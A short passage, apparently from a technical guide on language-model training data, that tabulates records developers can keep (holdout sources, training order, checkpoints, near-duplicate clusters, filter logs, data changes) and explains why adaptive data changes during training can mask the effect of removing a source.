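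The holdout is most useful alongside other records.

| Record | Later use |
|---|---|
| Excluded sources and the random seed that selected them | Compare recall of included and excluded sources |
| Training order, with an identifier for each document | Find when and how often the model trained on a source |
| Checkpoints, including the optimizer's settings and internal state | Restart just before a source first appears |
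| Clusters of near-duplicates | Remove every known copy together |
| Filter rules and the documents they removed | Repeat a test of a category |
| Changes made to the data during training | Separate a source's own effect from that of later data |

The last record matters when developers adjust the data in response to the model. In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested how well the model had learned invented facts every 1,000 steps and used the results to adjust how often those facts appeared in later batches. Removing an early mention could therefore lead to more mentions later, which would hide the effect of the removal. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers also report what a model trained on last, since that text can change how the model responds to later training without affecting its test scores before that training.
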